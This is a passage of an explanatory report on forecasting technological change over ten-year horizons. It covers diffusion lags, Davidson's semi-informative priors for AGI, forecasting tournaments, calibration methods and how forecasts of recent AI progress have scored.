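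Farmer and Lafond's formula shows roughly how much a short record matters. The term in brackets is 35 for a ten-year forecast based on four years of data, compared with 13 for solar modules in 2013. If AI resembles the technologies they studied, its yearly shocks are also likely to be larger, because AI is improving much faster than solar modules did.

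## Base rates for large technological change within a decade

Trend extrapolation needs years of measurements, but many ten-year claims concern things that do not exist yet. For these, a forecaster can estimate a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened within a decade. This requires defining the event, listing and counting the cases, and stating what the list leaves out. Choices at each step can change the estimate severalfold.

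### How long inventions take to reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach up to 166 countries. Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use tends to climb steeply at first and then level off, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has levelled off. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Nigeria adopted them in 1959.

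The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. Comin and Hobijn (2010), the published version of the paper, gives an average of 45. The lag shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

These lags end when a technology arrives in a country. Wide use can take decades longer, as it did with electric motors in American factories. Comin and Hobijn also discarded 394 of their 1,278 estimates as implausible because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention.

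*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) applied a similar method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. We can get a simple base rate by counting the technologies with an average lag of ten years or less. Four of the 31 (13%) qualify, all of them communication networks: the internet (6 years) and the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network (8, 7 and 2 years). The average lag was 14 years for personal computers, 23 for wind power, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

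The start dates explain part of the difference. Fink and colleagues date each mobile generation from its public launch, after years of development, but they date solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The list also leaves out failures such as Concorde, because the researchers chose major technologies that came into wide use in both rich and poor countries. The 13% is therefore the chance of a fast arrival for an invention that eventually succeeds, and the chance for a newly announced invention is presumably much lower.

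### How often progress jumps

Slow adoption does not rule out sudden leaps in what a technology can do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such leaps in history. The group started with around ninety suggestions, many of them from answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It then concentrated on cases that looked likely to contain a leap and examined 38 trends in about 21 fields.

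They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If, five years later, an invention raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

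*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that passed both tests. They include the first nuclear weapons, which produced a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which produced a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in message speed. Several other famous advances produced no jump of even ten years on the measures the researchers chose. These include penicillin, judged by US deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom.

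Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound because the researchers went looking for jumps. The 32% also includes trends with a jump at any point in the period examined, which for some trends was thousands of years. The average was 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. This rate is only a rough guide, because the choice of cases makes it too high, while the long stretches of ancient history make it too low for modern technologies.

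*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8% instead of 32%.

Counting jumps also requires deciding what the trend was. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we fit a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

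### Using finished projects to correct a plan

A base rate can also correct an optimistic plan. Planners usually estimate cost and time from the details of their own project, which is called the inside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommends an outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. He attributes bad estimates partly to honest optimism and partly to planners who deliberately understate costs. Both problems probably affect technology companies that announce launch dates to investors.

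The method is called reference class forecasting. Analysts list comparable finished projects and work out how often each size of cost overrun occurred. Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures* uses a class of 195 projects that includes French and Japanese high-speed railways. Planners decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept, and the distribution of past overruns gives the amount to add to the budget. For Switzerland's planned nuclear waste store, analysts calculated that a 50% chance of staying within budget required an extra 67%, and an 80% chance required an extra 202%.

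Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, which covers 107 major projects, reports that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method came in. This is good evidence that budgets became more realistic, but not that projects became cheaper, because a larger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. Other changes over the period may also have reduced overruns. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

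A forecaster could apply the same method to the delays of past technology projects. However, a list of finished projects omits abandoned ones, which are common among ambitious technologies. For example, a list of completed robotaxi services would omit Argo AI, Ford's driverless-car venture, and make such services look late but certain to arrive.

### Drug trials and claims about the body

Failures are easier to find in medicine, because companies have to register most clinical trials before anyone knows the results. The trade group BIO and two data firms followed drugs through trials from 2011 to 2020. About 52% passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 29% passed the second phase, which looks for early signs that the drug works, and 58% of the drugs that passed the second phase also passed the large trials of the third. Regulators eventually approved 91% of the drugs that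 companies submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering the first phase is eventually approved.

The successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. If roughly half of them need more than ten years, a drug that enters trials today has about a 4% chance of approval within a decade. Wong, Siah and Lo found a higher overall success rate of 13.8%, using data from 2000 to 2015 and a different way of tracing each drug's path. Both figures exclude the many compounds that fail in the laboratory.

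A prediction that regulators will approve at least one new drug for a disease is more likely to come true than a prediction that they will approve a particular drug. Suppose 20 drugs for the same disease enter trials, each with an independent 4% chance of approval within ten years. The chance that regulators approve at least one in that time is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. The real chance is lower, because drugs for the same disease often depend on the same theory of its cause and fail together.

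These durations are especially a problem for claims like Kurzweil's about life expectancy. A new drug typically takes about ten years of trials to reach patients, which leaves almost no time within a ten-year prediction for it to change how long people live. Surgical procedures don't go through the same approval process, but Fink and colleagues give average lags above ten years for them too: 13 years for heart surgery, 14 for kidney transplants and 19 for liver transplants.

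### Davidson's prior for AGI

AGI has never been developed, so its historical frequency is zero. That is a poor forecast for something researchers are actively trying to build. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) instead estimates the chance of success from the number of failed attempts. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

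He begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. After m real failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(m + 2). If each year since AI research began in 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

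Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of each attempt, which is arbitrary. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

His solution is to replace the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/k. This amounts to imagining one success and k − 1 failures before 1956. After m failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(k + m), so the chance of another failure is (k + m − 1)/(k + m). For the year after that, the chance of failure is (k + m)/(k + m + 1). When we multiply these fractions over n years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves:

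chance of n more failures = (k + m − 1)/(k + m + n − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success within n years = n/(k + m + n − 1)

With m = 0, the formula gives exactly 50% after k − 1 years, so a k of 300 means that we initially expected an even chance of success within 299 years.

By 2026 the field of AI was 70 years old. If nothing built so far meets Davidson's definition of AGI, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 2.6% (10/379) for k = 300 and 5.6% (10/179) for k = 100. Laplace's value, k = 2, gives 12.3%. If we count calendar years, 70 years of failure keep the chance below about one in eight, however easy we originally expected AGI to be.

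Davidson estimated k from four reference classes. The last column below applies the formula to his estimates, starting from 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are pursuing now | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
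| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. He considers the first class the most relevant, but it relies on a list of 11 successes, so he lowered his cautious estimate to allow for that selection. The third class contains only two events.

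The class of technologies that researchers are currently pursuing serves as a check on the other classes. Davidson supposes that researchers are working towards ten transformative technologies and doubts that even 0.5 of them, on average, will arrive per decade. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* lists some candidates, including mind reading and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If ten such goals had each gone unmet for 70 years and k were 100, the formula would predict 0.56 arrivals per decade. A much smaller k would therefore imply more breakthroughs than Davidson finds believable.

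He chose a k between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value, and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as one attempt. He took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field and about 11% for AI, so each calendar year of AI research is worth about two and a half ordinary years. For k = 300, the 70 failed years become 175 and the next ten become 25:

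25/(300 + 175 + 25 − 1) = 5.0%

This is nearly double the 2.6% from counting calendar years. The additional past failures do little to offset the additional future attempts, because setting k to 300 already builds in the assumption that the task is hard. With k = 2, the two effects almost cancel, and the estimate rises only from 12.3% to 12.4%.

Davidson's third measure is the computing power used to train the largest AI system, which has grown much faster than research effort. As of the end of 2020, his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% based on years, 8% based on research effort and 15% based on computing power. Combining different versions of the model gave about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

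The computing estimate averages 11% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 20% if it costs $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the lower scenario was out of date within about two years. But many of the attempts Davidson expected by 2036 have already taken place, and if none produced AGI, they count as further failures.

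One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and called the method useless. Davidson accepts that independent yearly attempts are unrealistic. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The results are similar partly because neither model includes information about how many steps remain. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, since AI systems were then far from AGI. The model also leaves out the progress AI has made since then.

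### One technology in three reference classes

The estimates from Davidson's four reference classes were within a factor of about three of each other, but estimates from different classes can vary far more. Suppose a company demonstrates a new brain implant that lets paralysed people type by thought, and a forecaster wants the chance that its average lag across countries will be ten years or less. The implant is an invention, a surgical treatment and a recent digital device, so the forecaster could reasonably use at least three classes from Fink and colleagues' data. The last column uses Laplace's rule for a mixed record, (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), because some classes are very small.

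| Reference class | Lag of ten years or less | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 technologies | 4 of 31 | 15% |
| Transplants and heart surgery | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Technologies invented since 1980 | 4 of 4 | 83% |

Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A broad class supplies more cases, but some of them, such as spinning machines and fertiliser, have little in common with the implant. A narrow class is more relevant but may contain only three or four cases. Surgery has no fast arrivals, yet its estimate is higher than the one for all technologies because three failures are weak evidence. More data on each class would make the three estimates more precise but wouldn't show which one to use.

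The forecaster can make some progress by asking why some technologies spread quickly. The technologies invented since 1980 are the internet and three mobile networks. For the mobile networks, the data measure how many people live within range of a signal, and one new mast can bring thousands of people into range at once. Each implant needs a surgeon and an operation, so medical technologies look like the closer comparison, even with so few cases. Choosing that comparison takes a judgement about causes as well as a count of cases.

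### New causes and the evidence they need

Base rates leave out anything new about the present case. In 2014, someone who counted the years in which programs had failed to beat the best Go players would have had no reason to expect a victory by 2016. The count left out DeepMind's neural networks and the computing power behind them. People who expect AGI soon object to base rates on similar grounds, because they think today's methods differ in kind from those of earlier decades.

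The objection is correct, but the base rate still determines how strong the evidence for a new cause has to be. A 2.6% chance is odds of 1 to 37. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive within ten years to how likely it is if AGI will not. To raise 2.6% to an even chance, the evidence must therefore be 37 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. From 5.6% the ratio needed is 17, and from 15% it is about 6.

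A company head's confident announcement is weak evidence that AGI is near, because someone seeking investment might make it either way. A new capability is stronger evidence if sceptics had said that only a system close to AGI could have it. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise a probability of 2.6% to almost 50%, but pieces of evidence about AI are seldom independent. Someone who starts from Davidson's 15% also can't count the rapid growth of computing power as new evidence, because that growth already raised the estimate to 15%.

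Nobody can measure these ratios directly, so two careful people can start from the same base rate and still disagree. Stating the ratio they each assign to each piece of evidence makes it easier to find where they differ.

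## Forecasting tournaments and methods that improve calibration

When two careful people start from the same base rate but reach different forecasts, their past scores are one guide to whom to believe. Old predictions seldom provide such scores, because few forecasters stated probabilities or answered the same questions as their rivals. Tournaments are designed to produce these scores. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe them as competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics.

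The organisers of a forecasting tournament set the questions, and the rules for settling them, before anyone answers. A question is precise enough if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. Entrants give probabilities, which lets the organisers measure calibration, and a proper scoring rule gives entrants a reason to report what they believe. Entrants are compared on the same questions, so none can get ahead by picking easy ones. The whole set may still be too easy, so the forecasts must also be compared with simple baselines.

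### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known early study of this kind in the 1980s. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and had collected more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*. The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields. Collins describes the usual format in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. An expert might divide ten points among three ranges for economic growth (below 1.75%, 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%) according to how likely each seemed.

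Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Specialists also struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They had trouble predicting leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators better than a forecast that simply extended base rates.

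People often exaggerate the results of Tetlock's 2005 study, which had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years. Muehlhauser notes that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results, and that the "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, or that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

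Tetlock also sorted the experts into "hedgehogs" and "foxes" by how they reasoned. Hedgehogs explained events through one big idea. Foxes drew on many sources and analytical tools, were comfortable with uncertainty and often said "however", according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. The foxes forecast better. Luu saw the same pattern in the futurists he graded. Some of the foxes' advantage may come from caution alone, since cautious people will be better calibrated in any group that is mostly overconfident.

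### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

As a side project, Tetlock asked some participants for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. Another, asked only in 1997, covered secessions and changes to national borders.

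Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
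| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At horizons of ten years or more, both groups of forecasters beat both baselines on nuclear weapons and on borders. This comparison understates their skill, because the base-rate forecast used the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts only for nuclear weapons.

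*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. In the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from non-specialists, and gave lower chances than non-specialists to Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Specialists did slightly worse than non-specialists on Iran, to which they gave 52%.

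The researchers attribute the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change in many ways, and no one person knows the politics of Sudan, Quebec and Kosovo equally well.

The evidence is thin, however. All the nuclear successes come from three countries, two of which tested their weapons within weeks of each other. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and they had to round small risks to 0% or 10% because the scale had steps of ten percentage points. The results also provide little evidence about forecasting inventions, since the bomb had existed since 1945. In this report's terms, the questions were closer to claims about adoption by governments.

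A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% among the others. The specialists scored better because no such attack took place, but a single attack would have put them behind. For risks of this kind, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event forecast with probability p happens. If a catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would receive twice the penalty of one who had given it 10% (4.6 against 2.3). Under the Brier score, the penalties would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81.

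### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one group, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which had 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

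The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams that shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the first superforecasters, the 60 best performers (about the top 2%), into five elite teams.

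The next table gives second-year scores on questions open for at least a month. The scores use Brier's original formula, so always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
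| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork cut the error of untrained people by about 18%. Superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams. They were as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week. Participants could choose which questions to answer, so these raw scores are not perfectly comparable, but the main differences remained when the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty.

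The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky in the first. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same result two years in a row. This is strong evidence of skill, but it does not show how skilled each person was, because the elite teams also gave them better colleagues. Among the wider group of participants, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness and frequent updating.

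The project then combined the individual forecasts statistically. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project's forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those figures include the gains from training, teams and selection, so they overstate the effect of combining the forecasts.

### Five steps towards a calibrated forecast

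A forecaster can apply these methods in sequence to a single question, such as whether regulators will eventually approve a drug that is about to enter human trials.

1. Start from a base rate. As the trial records showed, about 8% of such drugs win approval.

2. Break the question into parts. Here the parts are the three trial phases and the regulator's decision, each with its own success rate. A forecaster who knows that the drug closely resembles an approved one can raise the rate for the phase where this matters and leave the others alone.

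3. Update as evidence arrives, usually in small steps. If the drug passes the first phase, that phase's 52% success rate becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 15%. That is a large step because the news settles one part of the question. A mildly encouraging laboratory result might be only 1.2 times as likely if the drug will succeed as if it will fail, which would move 15% to about 17%. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that tournament forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were more accurate than those who made rare, large ones.

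4. Average several forecasts. Suppose that five people, after the first phase, say 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The average is 20%. If regulators approve the drug, the average forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.64, while the five people's penalties average 0.645. If the drug fails, the figures are 0.04 and 0.045. The gain is 0.005 both times because it always equals the variance of the forecasts. The average therefore can't score worse than its typical member, though it can score worse than the best one.

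5. Adjust the average if there is a reason to. Forecasters call it extremising when they move an average away from a starting point, and the same formula can also move it back:

new odds = starting odds × (average odds / starting odds)^a

A value of *a* above 1 moves the forecast further from the starting point, and a value below 1 moves it closer. In the example, the starting point is the base rate of 15% (odds of 0.176), and the average is 20% (odds of 0.25). Using *a* = 2 gives odds of 0.354, or 26%, and using *a* = 0.5 gives 17%.

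Extremising makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises. If they have all read the same press release, combining their forecasts adds no new evidence, and the extremising factor *a* should stay at 1. A group that has been overconfident in the past needs a value below 1. Forecasters normally choose *a* by testing it on questions that have already been settled, which is hard to do at a ten-year horizon.

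The result depends as much on the starting point as on the value of a. A common version of the method starts from 50%, or odds of 1. With a = 2, that version would turn the same 20% average into 6%, even though the five people's average was above the base rate.

Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with a more complex method that starts from a base rate and estimates how much separate information the forecasters have. With enough forecasters, the complex method did best at 5 and 10 years, and simple averaging was slightly ahead at 25. Disagreement at 25 years may have been mostly random error, which averaging removes. The complex method also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers gave it the base rates that actually occurred.

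Breaking a question into parts can also reveal disagreement between forecasters whose final numbers match. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives 90% and 20%. Both arrive at 18%, so averaging their answers changes nothing. But the regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006. If the two had compared their reasoning and each adopted the other's better estimate, they would have reached 81%.

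### From a few months to ten years

Muehlhauser reports that most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. Ten years is about 36 times as long as the project's average question stayed open. Much of the forecasters' accuracy also came from following the news as the deadline approached, which doesn't help someone who has to act on a ten-year forecast today.

The first-week scores are therefore the most relevant. The superforecasters already had a large lead then, so it didn't depend only on late news. The benefit of training is less certain, because it was statistically significant in the first week of questions in the first year but not in the second. In the 25-year data, the nuclear specialists were more accurate at five years and also lost accuracy more slowly. Some skill probably carries over to longer forecasts, but nobody has measured how much of a superforecaster's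 advantage remains after ten years. *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a tournament in which 20 professional forecasters answered questions reaching up to a century ahead, may eventually help measure this.

Forecasters also have less incentive to be careful over long horizons, since a prediction made in 2026 about 2036 won't be scored for ten years. Organisers can score intermediate events instead, such as the result of a drug's next trial, but this rewards long-range accuracy only if those events are closely linked to the final outcome. Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. If the other group is trying hard to be right, the best way to predict its answer may be to work out the right answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about threats to humanity, used this method. However, reciprocal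 scoring also rewards forecasters for sharing the other group's mistakes.

Organisers can immediately check whether a set of forecasts is consistent. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, it has a 19% chance over ten years (1 − 0.9²) and a 41% chance over 25 (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people in Tetlock's long-range study who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this rule implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to following it. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, because someone can start with a figure that is far too high and apply the rule perfectly.

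Tetlock and colleagues also want rival schools of thought to bet their reputations on new results before seeing them. In their example, sceptics of long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that a planned study will find a substantial advantage for experts, and optimists give 50%. If the study finds that advantage, a reader who had thought the two sides equally credible should give five-to-one odds, or an 83% chance, that the optimists are right. If it doesn't, that chance should fall to 36%.

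### AI systems against professional forecasters

AI systems now compete in these tournaments too. From January to April 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tested 173 forecasting bots on 297 questions about events due by May. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots, which it chose by their results on the remaining questions.

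The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.247). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A lead of 1.25 points therefore means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points, or about 18%.

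Ninety-nine questions are too few to prove that the teams were equal. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes, so the conditions may have favoured the humans. AI companies have also released stronger models since then.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warns against reading too much into such a result. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, with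 a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters a lot. Researchers also test many systems every two weeks, so one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable.

Both comparisons so far use short-horizon questions. Researchers have backtested Moore's and Wright's laws, but they can't easily do the same with a language model's ten-year forecasts. If they ask a current model to forecast 2025 as if it were 2015, it may already have learned the answer from its training data, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably solve the problem. A fair ten-year test would have to use questions about the mid-2030s.

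## How forecasts of recent AI progress have scored

Forecasts about AI in the mid-2030s can't be scored yet, but since 2019 several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. Most of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead, so they are weak evidence about accuracy over a decade. They are more useful for seeing which kinds of claim people got wrong, and whether they overestimated or underestimated progress.

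### The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

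| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than it expected about half the time. Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off.

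Forecasts for two climate technologies erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, although the AI and climate experts were presumably different people.

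The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a baseline that assumed no change or a simple trend extrapolation. These baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly along a trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

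The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. But accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with the risks people gave for 2100, so the short-run scores support neither optimists nor pessimists about human survival.

### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned an earlier set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could be due to chance.

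Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the questions about computing and paper counts. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

The forecasts were not very accurate. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher scores are better and zero means spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, which is a low standard. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, four times as many outcomes should fall in the second range as in the first,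 so the optimistic errors were much larger than the forecasters had allowed for.

Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts looking about two years ahead were less accurate than those looking less than a year ahead. A smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, with 34 settled questions, showed no bias and scored 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. The later tournament had harder questions, which may explain part of the difference.

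### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast what AI would be like by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest found most respondents through social media and its newsletter, and they were not typical. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

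| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
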